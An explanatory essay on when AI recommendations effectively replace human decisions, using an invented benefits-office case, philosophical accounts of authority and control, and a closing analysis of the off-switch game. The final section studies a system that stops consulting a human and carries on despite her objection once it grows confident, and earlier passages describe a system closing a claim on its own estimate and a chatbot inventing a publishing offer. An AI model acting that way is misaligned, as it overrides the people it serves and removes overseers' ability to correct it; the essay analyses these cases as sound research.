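# When AI Judgment Takes the Place of Human Decisions: Concepts, Evidence and Safeguards

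## What it means for an AI's judgment to replace a human decision

An AI system's judgment replaces a human decision when the system's output determines what happens in a case, even though a person still has the authority to decide and usually still signs off. This issue arises in courts, clinics, benefit offices and armed forces. Engineers faced an early form of it in the 1970s, when they had to divide work between human operators and computers. It is now also a concern in AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI.

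In an invented case, a benefits officer decides whether payments to claimants continue. A computer system gives every file a fraud score from 0 to 100 and recommends stopping the payment if the score is above 70. The officer has four minutes per file. She can accept the recommendation with one click, but has to write a justification if she rejects it. If a justification takes six minutes to write, each rejection uses up the time for one and a half other files.

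The officer has formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. Effective authority is actual control over the outcome, and the description so far doesn't establish who has it. If she reads the papers and rejects the score whenever they contradict it, the score is an advisory judgment, one that she weighs against other reasons and can reject in practice. If payments stop whenever the score passes 70, whatever the papers show, the score is a decisive judgment, one that fixes the outcome, and her approval has no effect. The same software could be used in both cases, with the difference due to the deadline, the form, the manager and the officer's habits. Even in the second case, effective authority may not have passed to the machine, because somebody chose the number 70, and that person may now control more outcomes than the officer does.

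An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. The officer overrides when she keeps paying a claimant who scored 85, and also when she stops paying one who scored 10. A refusal is a "no" that stops an action, and it can come from an official, an operator or the person affected. Continuing to pay the claimant who scored 85 is therefore both an override and a refusal, while stopping payment to the one who scored 10 is only an override, because the system had not proposed an action for her to stop.

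Suppose the officer agrees with the score in 97 files out of 100. She may have assessed each file and reached the same view, or she may have shown deference, which is adopting the AI's judgment because the AI gave it. The office's records would look the same either way. Cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think for themselves, is one way to tell the two apart. For example, the officer could record her own view before she sees the score. Deference can be reasonable, since she may have good grounds for thinking the score is more accurate than her own four-minute reading of a file. It becomes automation bias when, despite contrary evidence, she follows automated advice or misses a problem the system failed to flag. Say a claimant scores 85 because a large sum reached her bank account, but a letter in the file shows that the sum was late wages, properly declared. An officer who reads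 the letter and stops the payment anyway shows the bias. So does an officer who approves a claim that scored 10 despite a visibly altered payslip in the file. Experiments can test how common this is in practice.

Tony Bader, a technology executive, describes the same gap in ordinary business in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). A recruiter approves a shortlist and a credit officer approves a loan, but by then the system has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. Bader adds that oversight becomes "ceremonial" once managers have to defend every departure from the algorithm. His opinion piece doesn't measure that effect, though the time taken by the six-minute justification makes it easy to believe. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that human authority is effective only if the human's choice shapes the outcome. If a physician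 disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, the system must let the physician change it, and the changed result must take effect. The benefits office formally meets this requirement, because the officer can type in a different answer. Meaningful human review also requires that the reviewer have the information, time and competence to reach a different answer.

### The levels of automation

The best-known attempt to describe such arrangements comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people work with remotely controlled vehicles that carry sensors and mechanical arms. According to Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed their levels of automation to counter the idea, common at the time, that a system is either automated or not. The table below follows the condensed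 version in common use and adds a right-hand column showing what each level leaves to the person before anything happens.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | Chooses among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses from the short list |
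| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or leaves it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or withholds approval |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time for a veto | Vetoes in time, or lets it happen |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it so decides | Nothing |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

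At levels 2 to 5, nothing happens until a person has chosen or approved something, and at level 6 silence counts as approval. An auditor who finds the officer's signature on a file therefore learns only that the office probably works somewhere between level 1, where the officer does everything herself, and level 5, where she clicks to approve a finished recommendation. Even if the auditor knew the exact level, he would not know how much the officer actually decides, since an officer at level 5 might reject a third of the suggestions or might never have rejected one. Lawyers have trouble saying when a decision counts as automated for the same reason, because an approval step is compatible with almost any division of effective authority.

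The order of the levels is less certain than their numbering implies. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that fetching options seems a lesser role than selecting one, but that it is unclear who holds the power when whoever fetches the options can also filter them and the person choosing has no other way to know what they were. Suppose the benefits office saves time by sending the officer only the files that score above 70. She may decide each of those with great care, but she makes no decision about the others and doesn't know what is in them.

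Johnson and colleagues also went back to the original table, whose title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later writers applied it to whole systems and organisations, and Sheridan himself expressed surprise at how seriously people took the levels. For the officer, the single step is "stop this payment". Choosing the data, setting the threshold, picking the files and handling the appeal are separate steps, and each could be at a different level. The original work also broke each level down into elementary functions, such as getting options, selecting, approving, starting and telling. One level has the computer inform the human in plenty of time to stop it, but Johnson and colleagues noticed that the list contains no function for stopping, which matters for refusal.

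In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also objects to the scale, because a single line from human to machine treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. He puts automation and control on separate axes and recommends designs that are high on both. The benefits office could do this by letting software collect and sort all the papers, then giving the officer twenty minutes and full discretion. A clerk who adds up points on a paper form and must stop the payment at 70 has neither automation nor control. People could therefore lose effective authority over decisions before AI existed. AI extends this loss to more kinds of decision because it can process a medical history or a letter of appeal, which a points form can't.

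### Judgment, calculation and accountability

The classic moral objection comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a fairly simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's sentences into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) warned that no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", and that people would then have no basis for challenging it. A claimant who disputes her score of 85 would face this problem, because the officer would point to the score and the software supplier would point to the data.

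Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976) bases its argument on the distinction between judgment and calculation. He defined calculation as a logical process that can have only one outcome, and denied that "judgment" was the proper word for what a computer produces. Just Tech's short summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes this as the difference between deciding, which can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgment and draws on emotions and other things outside mathematics.

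Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might even be correct. His objection, as the digital culture scholar David Berry quotes it in *The Limits of Computation*, was that computers make them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Greater accuracy would not answer this objection. Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes more of the passage, which ends with a second argument, that we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom because we now have no way of making them wise. If someone did build a wise computer, the second argument would no longer apply, but the first still would. A reader who thinks that a sound decision is sound whoever or whatever made it can accept the second argument and reject the first.

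A shorter statement of the worry circulates as a photograph of a page from a 1979 IBM training course. The page reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that computers must therefore never make management decisions. Willison (2025) traces the page's known history in *A computer can never be held accountable*. Someone found it among their father's work papers and seems to have first posted the photograph in 2017. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy. An article on IBM's website, *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), nonetheless opens by quoting the line as coming from a 1979 training manual. The page is probably genuine, but nobody can now check what was on the surrounding pages.

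As an argument, the line needs one more premise, that only someone whom others can hold to account may decide. Many people would accept that, but the benefits office already complies. On paper, the officer makes the management decision and answers for it, and the computer makes none. If the score is decisive in practice, though, she takes the blame for outcomes she doesn't control. In Bonderud's article, the consultant Guy Pearce describes the opposite failure, in which accountability spreads over a whole organisation and often nobody ends up accountable.

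### Decisions, intentions and refusals

A decision is only one of the things an AI's judgment can displace. In the benefits office, the decision is whether to stop a particular payment. The score displaces that decision when the outcome follows the score whatever the officer would have concluded.

A system can replace a person's intention, meaning what they want done, with its own estimate of that intention, without contradicting anyone. Suppose a claimant starts filling in a form to report a new part-time job. The system estimates from thousands of earlier cases that people who open this form want to end their claim, so it closes hers. In fact, she wanted to keep receiving a reduced payment. No official ruled against her or overrode her, and the records will show that the claim was closed at her request. A more accurate estimate makes such cases rarer, but the system still acts without the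 claimant having asked it to.

People can lose the power to refuse while still forming intentions and making decisions. For example, a claimant may say clearly that she does not agree to a check of her bank account, and everyone may understand her. Under the procedure, however, her answer counts as a sign of risk, twenty points are added to her score, and the check goes ahead. Her "no" is not a refusal, because it stopped nothing. The same can happen to an official. If an officer's "no" just sends the file to a colleague who sees the same score under the same deadline, her objection only delays the outcome by a day. Keeping a human decider therefore does not guarantee that anyone's refusal still works, and a procedure can honour the claimant's refusal without involving an official.

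### Why stakes, irreversibility and scale matter

Few people mind when a spam filter makes the final decision. Liu and Xu would let AI decide alone in low-risk routine work such as data entry, let it propose decisions under human supervision in medium-risk work such as content moderation, and limit it to a supporting role in high-risk uses such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons. Sorting cases this way requires deciding whose risk counts. In Bonderud's article, Pearce rates automated lending as fairly low-stakes, since at worst borrowers default and the lender goes to court, and contrasts it with deciding the order in which a hospital sees patients, where a mistake could mean death. That rating considers the lender's risk, and a family wrongly denied a loan might rate the stakes differently.

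Irreversibility matters because a refusal or an appeal is most useful while the action can still be stopped. If the office wrongly stops a payment and restores it after three months, it can send the missing money, but it can't restore a tenancy that the claimant lost in the second month. Weizenbaum proposed a similar general rule. According to the education technologist Stephen Downes, Weizenbaum wanted to reject applications of computing with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, and gave automatic speech recognition as an example. Downes finds this part of the argument weak, and the example suggests how hard the rule is to apply in advance. The rule works better for single acts with known consequences, such as an eviction or a missile launch, than for whole technologies.

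When many officers follow one scoring system, they all repeat its errors. A careless officer harms the people in her own files, and a colleague who handles similar files may notice. If fifty officers follow the same system, each handling fifteen files an hour for seven hours, they process 5,250 files a day. A flaw that wrongly pushes two per cent of those files over the threshold would make 105 people lose their payments every day, all for the same reason. Since every officer agrees with the score, they have no disagreements that could lead them to notice the flaw. Once someone does find it, however, one correction fixes it for the whole office, whereas correcting the separate habits of fifty officers would take much longer.

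### The dispute

People have two different worries about the benefits office, and the first is that humans will lose authority over its decisions. Those who hold this view think the claimant is entitled to a decision by someone who can understand her reasons, answer for the result and refuse to go along with the AI's score. If an officer signs the decision but has no power to change it, they think the office has deceived her about who decided. They add that authority may be hard to recover, because officers who only confirm scores stop learning how to judge a file.

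Others worry about keeping human judgments that are worse than the AI's. Officers are tired, hurried and inconsistent, and some are prejudiced. If the score is right more often than the officer, making it easier for her to reject the score may bring back mistakes, and those mistakes harm claimants too. On this view, requiring a human to decide protects the dignity of the process but harms the people who go through it.

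Neither camp has reason to defend the office's current procedure. One would give the officer more time and drop the rule that she must justify her decision only when she departs from the score. The other might stop requiring her signature and have her work on appeals instead. The choice between them depends partly on facts, above all on whether her overrides are right more often than the scores they replace. It also depends on whether an office owes claimants a person who could have rejected the score, even if that person would have been wrong more often than the machine.

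## Conceptual arguments: when advice becomes a decision

Suppose the benefits office also runs its system on new claims, and in one month the system recommends refusing 300 of them. Sixty of these recommendations are wrong because the claimants are entitled to the money. A reviewer confirms 291 refusals and overturns nine, all of which were wrong. She has agreed with the system 97% of the time and caught 15% of its errors. Whether she or the system decided these claims depends on what makes a judgment decisive. There are at least four possible answers, which concern how she reasons, what the whole arrangement responds to, what would have happened if she or the system had judged differently, and who chose her options.

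### Directives and advice

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how a directive differs from advice. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Advice adds to the reasons a person already has. When a friend who knows about cars warns a buyer that a certain model rusts, the buyer weighs the warning against the price and may buy the car anyway. A directive from an authority replaces some of the person's existing reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that the directive gives a reason to act, plus an "exclusionary" reason not to act on certain other considerations. Raz called this a pre-emptive reason, and its scope can be limited. A manager's instruction may pre-empt an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the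 task is dangerous.

By this criterion, the recommendation is advice if the reviewer weighs it together with the payslips and letters, and it works as a directive if she acts on it instead of them. It can work as a directive even if she reads the whole file, because she may not act on what she read.

A fraud score of 85, though, is at most a reason to believe that a claim is suspect. The encyclopedia separates theoretical authorities, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. Here the directive to refuse comes from the office's rule about scores above 70. A reviewer who refuses every claim above 70 may therefore be obeying the manager who wrote the rule rather than deferring to the software.

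### Could Raz's theory license deference to an AI?

According to Raz's normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating A's directives as binding than by working from those reasons herself. Raz had people and institutions in mind, but the thesis still makes sense if A is an AI system.

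The reviewer has reason to pay people who are entitled and to refuse the rest. Suppose she is right in 85% of cases when she works alone, which means 45 mistakes in 300. If she followed a system that is right about 80% of its refusals, she would make 60 mistakes, so the thesis gives the system no authority over her. If the system were right 90% of the time, she would make 30 mistakes by following it, and the thesis would seem to support doing so. Under the thesis, the same system could have authority over her but not over a better colleague, or on questions about bank records but not on questions about disability.

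Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines a parallel view about belief, which he calls AI preemptionism. It holds that once an AI system is a recognised authority in a domain, its output should replace the user's own reasons. The main support is the track-record argument, which Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski made for human authorities. According to this argument, if an adviser reliably outperforms you, weighing your own evidence alongside its advice risks making you less accurate.

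The reviewer's record shows where the track-record argument can go wrong. Complete deference would have left 60 errors, but her nine overrides reduced that to 51 because she stepped in only where she could tell that the system was wrong. The argument works when people can't identify such cases, so an office would have to find out whether its reviewers can. Critics of Raz have made the related objection that nobody can know when to depart from a directive without doing the deliberation it was meant to replace. Raz answered that people should look only for clear cases and let the others go. The reviewer's nine overrides, all correct, are roughly what that policy would produce.

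Lange himself rejects AI preemptionism. He worries that users will assume a system with an impressive record has already taken their evidence into account. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict also has no other reasoning to replace it. He proposes instead that users treat the AI's output as one reason among others and not defer to it in four situations: the question lies outside the system's validated domain, the system shows signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The letter about late wages in the earlier example would be evidence of this last kind.

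In all other situations, however, Lange's user defers. That puts Lange closer to Raz than the labels suggest, since a Razian authority can also have a limited scope. The practical difference is that Lange's user must keep watching for exceptions, which a reviewer with four minutes per file has little time to do. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities, because authorities need sustained accuracy, ongoing reliability checks and ways for users to notice exceptions. A better model would help with accuracy, but the other two depend largely on the office.

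Raz's theory has further conditions. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three that bear on AI:

- **Dependence.** The authority must base its directives on an attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the subject. A score that rises with a claimant's postcode, because fraud was once common there, could be fairly accurate and still fail this condition, since a postcode has no bearing on entitlement.
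- **Knowability.** Subjects must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. A reviewer who never hears how her refusals fare on appeal can't know whether the system outperforms her. Kirby finds Raz inconsistent about whether she must actually hold such a belief. If she must, following an authority is compatible with relying on her own judgment, because her judgment led her to trust it.
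- **Independence.** Sometimes it matters more to decide for oneself than to decide correctly, as when someone chooses a present for a parent.

A person whose claim is under review may have a stake in who decides it. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people facing some high-stakes decisions deserve a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for them, even if human experts would agree that the AI's answer was correct. On this view, a particular person has to take responsibility for the decision when making it, and having someone to blame for errors isn't enough. Susienka leaves the exact limits of a right to a human decision to public debate.

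Even when every condition holds, the system has no right to be obeyed. The philosopher Stephen Darwall describes a financial adviser whose client would do better by following the adviser's instructions. The adviser still has no standing to demand obedience. Raz could reply that people are free not to pursue money. The reviewer lacks that freedom, because her job is to decide claims correctly. But she owes that duty to claimants and her employer, not to the software.

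The encyclopedia also gives a stranger case, taken from Thomas Christiano. George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run their weapons factory because he knows he will do it badly. He serves his own reasons best by following their orders, so the thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Most people would reject that conclusion. Good results from obedience don't show that whoever gives the orders is entitled to give them. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) similarly complain that researchers have written a lot about the fairness of automated decisions but little about why those in control are entitled to decide.

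Under the normal justification thesis, a reviewer could therefore be justified in deferring to an AI within a domain where she has good grounds to think it outperforms her. But the thesis wouldn't show that the office was entitled to install the system.

### Tracking and tracing

A different criterion came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" over these weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what that meant. A person "in the loop" may only push a button when a light comes on. An operator who deliberately launches a weapon makes a real causal contribution, but may not understand what the weapon can do.

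Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based two requirements for designers on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. As Liu and Xu summarise the theory, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Given their objection to the ignorant operator, that person should understand the system well enough to be fairly held responsible.

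One could test tracking in the benefits office by adding a morally relevant fact to a file, such as the letter about late wages, and seeing whether the outcome changes. The arrangement fails the test if the refusal stands because the software doesn't process letters and the reviewer has no time to read them. The office's refusal of 51 entitled claimants suggests such a failure, provided that proof of their entitlement was in the files. If nobody told the reviewer that a fifth of the recommendations are wrong, she is a poor candidate for tracing, and a manager who knew the error rate and still set the four-minute limit is a better one.

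These conditions test whether people control a system, not whether a person decided the case. A program that starts paying a state pension on everyone's 67th birthday could meet both. It responds to the relevant fact, and officials who understand it can answer for it, yet no human decides any individual pension. Conversely, a reviewer who overturns recommendations out of prejudice has effective authority but fails the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept the pension program, since they argue that high machine autonomy is compatible with human control. Their conditions therefore wouldn't support a claimant who wants a person to decide.

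It is also unclear whose reasons count when people in the chain disagree. A minister may want less fraud, a manager faster decisions and a reviewer fair ones, and no system can track all of these equally. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to make the framework easier to apply but first has to resolve an ambiguity in it. Liu and Xu find that meaningful human control itself has no universally accepted definition.

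### Two counterfactual questions

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses a minimal definition of power from political theory, in which Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he wouldn't otherwise do. We can test for effective authority in the same way, by asking whether a different judgment by the reviewer would have changed the outcome (power) and whether a different output from the AI would have changed her judgment (influence).

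If she has no power to stop the refusal, her judgment makes no difference, and it hardly matters what influenced it. This happens when her objection only sends the file to a colleague who confirms the refusal. If she has that power and the AI does not influence her, she decides. The difficult case is when she could stop the refusal but her judgment follows the AI's recommendation.

An AI system can influence a person's decision without her deferring to it. For example, it may point to a payslip she had missed, and she may check it and change her mind for a good reason. Testing for deference requires changing the recommendation while keeping the evidence the same, as in experiments that randomise the AI's recommendation. If her judgment still changes, she is following the recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice uses a looser test, asking whether the final decision "draws strongly" on an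 automated score.

A second reviewer who never saw the recommendations, and who was right 85% of the time whether or not the system was, would agree with 204 of the 240 correct refusals and, by mistake, with nine of the 60 wrong ones. That is agreement on 213 of the 300 refusals, or 71%.

| How the office handles the 300 recommendations | Refusals confirmed | Wrong refusals caught | Correct refusals overturned | Total mistakes left |
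|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 300 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Uses the original reviewer | 291 | 9 | 0 | 51 |
| Uses the independent reviewer | 213 | 51 | 36 | 45 |

The independent reviewer catches 51 of the 60 errors but makes 36 new ones, so she ends up with 45 errors, only six fewer than the original reviewer. All 51 of the original reviewer's errors are refusals of people who are entitled to money, whereas the independent reviewer refuses nine such people and pays 36 who aren't entitled. An office that mainly fears overpayment might prefer the original reviewer, but most claimants would prefer the independent one.

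Suppose that without the recommendations, the original reviewer would have judged every case as the independent one did, and that her nine overrides are among the 51. Seeing the recommendations then changed her judgment in 78 cases. In 36 of them it stopped her from wrongly overturning a refusal, and in 42 it led her to miss an error she would have caught. This is good evidence of deference, but it depends on knowing how she would have judged alone, which we can't learn from the 97%.

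Two accurate judges of the same files will often agree. If the system had been wrong in only six of the 300 cases, and a reviewer working alone was right 98% of the time, they would agree on about 288 files, or 96%, without the reviewer deferring to the system.

They may also have the same gaps in their evidence. The 71% figure is based on the assumption that the independent reviewer does as well on files the system gets wrong as on the others. Suppose that in 51 of the 60 wrong cases, the document that proves entitlement never reached the office. A careful reviewer who had never seen a recommendation would refuse those claims too, and might well agree with exactly 291 of the recommendations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this point in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. If two cases leave identical records but differ in the fact that matters, any checker who reads only the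 record must treat them alike, and so will be wrong about one of them. Adding more checkers of the same record doesn't help. Their example is a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, which looks the same on the page as a real one. The benefits office could remedy the problem by telephoning the claimant.

A lower agreement rate wouldn't prove independence either. A reviewer who overturned every tenth refusal without reading it would agree with the system 90% of the time. On average, she would correct six errors and reverse 24 correct refusals. The original reviewer probably did exercise judgment when she overturned nine refusals, because all nine were wrong. Nine refusals picked at random would include about two wrong ones.

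To find out about the other 291, the office could use cognitive forcing on a sample of files. It would also need to fully investigate randomly chosen refusals to establish the correct answers, because appeals can provide them only for people who appeal. The office could plant some errors where the file plainly contains contrary evidence, to test whether she misses errors because she defers to the system or because documents are missing. Records of which documents she opened and for how long would help a little, as would checking that her overrides took effect. The claims that the system recommended paying need the same tests, since she may defer on those too.

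Even with all this data, asking whether a person could have changed the outcome can mislead when people decide jointly. Suppose an office overturns a refusal only if two reviewers both object, and both confirm the refusal. Neither could have changed the outcome alone, so each seems powerless, although together they could have overturned the refusal.

### Who sets the options

The counterfactual questions also take the reviewer's options as given. Suppose her screen lets her refuse a claim or refer it for a fraud investigation, but not pay a reduced amount. Even if her choice always determined the outcome and the recommendation never influenced her, the screen's designer would still have excluded an outcome she might have preferred.

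Lazar defines automatic authorities as computational systems used to exercise power over people by substantially determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. He gives the example of contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had to work with a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google developed. The companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but couldn't support manual contact tracing. A health minister could still decide whether to launch an app, but the companies had already settled how to weigh privacy against public health, which Lazar thinks they had no authority to do.

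Lazar measures power by how strongly it affects someone (degree), how much of that person's life it affects (scope), and how many people one party can affect (concentration). COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is an example of highly concentrated power. Previously, an individual could influence bail decisions across several jurisdictions only through the proper legislative and judicial processes. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could influence them by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Susienka adds that COMPAS was never meant to be used on its own, but in practice it often is.

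In these examples the power belongs to people. Lazar thinks a system very likely holds power itself if it can substantially affect someone, could do otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. He regards chatbots as fairly clear cases. That seems premature, since the companies that run chatbots can retrain or withdraw them, and it is debatable how much control this gives the companies over any one conversation. The benefits system, with its human-made threshold of 70, is far from meeting Lazar's conditions.

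*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) builds on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of big decisions, which transform a person's life and are hard to reverse. Opting, in this sense, requires more than selecting from a list, because the person must face the choice as her own and be aware of the life she gives up. She could instead be converted, meaning that pressure moves her to a new outlook, or she could drift through small steps into a commitment she never recognised. Ji argues that AI systems can leave people converted or drifting while they appear to be opting.

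One of Ji's cases is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, even though AI is also reducing the simpler programming work that graduates used to start with. Another is a security guard in China who wrote poems. A chatbot praised them, invented a publishing contract and told him where to meet an agent. The guard freely chose to go, but the chatbot had made up the opportunity.

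Ji thinks human oversight wrongly focuses on whether the judge or caseworker reasons well, and neglects whether the affected person can understand and reshape what is happening. Procedures that tell a rejected applicant what to change also come late, because somebody has already set the applicant's goal. If a benefits office used AI to rank retraining courses for the unemployed, a claimant might choose freely from the top three and never learn why nursing wasn't among them.

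Ji argues from illustrations and doesn't measure how often the illusion occurs. Measuring it would be hard, because Ji says it can arise even when people have many options and feel no pressure, and it is unclear what would count as evidence that someone was free of it. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets also shape people's ambitions, but says AI can compress a slow process of trying things out into one ready-made path. Researchers could study whether AI does this more than a school careers adviser does. More concretely, Ji recommends that systems admit what they can't predict about a future life and fit their guidance to people's actual circumstances, and that institutions keep records and offer second chances when a recommended path fails.

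Li and colleagues would let machines do much of the routine checking while people keep authority over goals and standards. They call this a structural requirement, but it largely follows from their decision to consider only systems that serve human purposes, so the argument for it is weaker than their proof about checkers.

### Human advisers settle decisions too

A judge may adopt a psychiatrist's conclusion without being able to check it, and a family doctor may act on a radiologist's report without looking at the scan. If a human expert's advice can settle a decision, it may seem arbitrary to object when an AI's does. All four criteria apply to human advisers too, and a judge who always follows the same psychiatrist has handed over effective authority. Decisive advice is therefore not wrong in itself, but human and AI advisers differ in ways that affect how much protection people need.

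A psychiatrist who signs a report can lose her licence over it. Software can't be penalised in this way, but the organisation that uses it can be liable. Li and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument. People can therefore be compensated for errors in AI advice. Susienka would answer that a company that compensates someone afterwards has not taken responsibility for that particular person at the time of the decision, as the psychiatrist should.

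Scale also matters, because a second opinion helps little when every office uses the same system and so makes the same errors. If three experts are each wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only 0.8% of cases. The figure would be higher for real experts, because they share textbooks and training. But if three offices run the same deterministic system on the same files, and that system is wrong in 20% of cases, all three offices will be wrong in 20% of cases.

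Scale is another advantage, because an office can test a system on ten thousand old cases before using it, far more than any psychiatrist could be tested on. Lange also notes that AI systems don't get tired and face no social or economic pressure themselves, though the companies that sell them do.

Lawyers can cross-examine a psychiatrist and may notice hesitation or a gap in the reasoning. Lange argues that AI systems lack such signs of failure. This is truer of a bare score than of a chatbot, which can answer follow-up questions. But more explanation may not make people more critical. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a model's visible reasoning encourages people to see it as human-like and intellectually superior, and so to defer to it. Asking questions protects the claimant only if the reviewer can check the answers against other evidence, such as the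 payslip or the claimant's own account.

### The criteria compared

| Criterion | The AI's judgment is decisive when | Where the criterion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | The reviewer acts on the recommendation in place of the evidence | Office records don't show how she reasoned, and her deference may be justified |
| Tracking and tracing | The outcome ignores the relevant reasons, or no informed person can answer for it | A fully automatic system can pass, so a pass doesn't show that a human decided |
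| Counterfactual test | Her judgment can't change the outcome, or it changes with the recommendation while the evidence stays the same | It misjudges joint decisions and takes the available options for granted |
| Control of options | The system determines which choices the reviewer or claimant can see or make | Every institution narrows options, and the criterion sets no limit on how much is acceptable |

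## Systems that act on their own estimate of what people want

The system closed the claimant's case because most people who open that form want to end their claim, but it could have asked her first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether such a system has any reason to ask, and to stop if the answer is no. It uses a small mathematical model to study when a machine would let a person switch it off.

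### The off-switch game

A robot, which can stand for any AI system, is considering an action worth some amount U to a human. U may be negative. The human knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it, and the robot's sole aim is to get as much value for the human as it can. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act without consulting anyone, and the human gets U.
- It can switch itself off, and the human gets 0.
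- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets 0.

Without the human's help, the robot can either act, which has an expected value of E[U], or do nothing, which is worth 0, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and refuses when it is negative, so waiting for the human's decision is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This can't be lower, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, and so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, even if the robot is very confident that the action is good. The robot waits because a refusal would show that the action was bad, not because a rule requires it to obey.

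The argument works only if the human's decision to switch the robot off depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would give the robot a mixture of U and 0, which can't beat choosing the better of the two itself. The robot would then have no reason to keep its off switch working.

Real people fall between these extremes. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, and the human refuses one in five good actions and allows one in five harmful ones. Acting is worth 9 − 5 = 4. Waiting for her decision is worth (0.9 × 0.8 × 10) − (0.1 × 0.2 × 50) = 6.2, so the system waits. It then collects more data and lowers its estimated probability of harm to 0.01.

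| Probability of harm | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Value of waiting if she errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 9 | 6.2 |
| 0.01 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 7.82 |

Now the system acts without asking. The human is no worse at her job, but she has fewer harmful actions to catch and still blocks a fifth of the good ones. With these payoffs, the system stops asking when the probability of harm drops below about 4.8%.

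Suppose she objects anyway, and the system is free to decide what to do about it. Her objection will stop the system only if it was already uncertain enough about whether the action was safe. If it started from a 10% chance of harm, her "no" raises that to 31%, the action's expected value falls to about −8.5, and the system stops. If it started from 1%, the same "no" raises the chance of harm only to 3.9%, the expected value is still about +7.7, and the system carries on.

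If the 1% estimate is correct, she gains an average of 1.58 per action from this. But suppose the true figure is 10% and the system has a mistaken model of what she wants. Of 1,000 such actions, 100 are harmful and all of them go ahead, whereas she would have let only 20 through. The system is also unlikely to find its mistake, because it has stopped asking the person who could point it out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a slightly kinder pattern of human error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

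Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision when it is uncertain about the action's value and when she is good at judging that value. It has less reason to wait when it has a strong expectation about the value and she often overrules it. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

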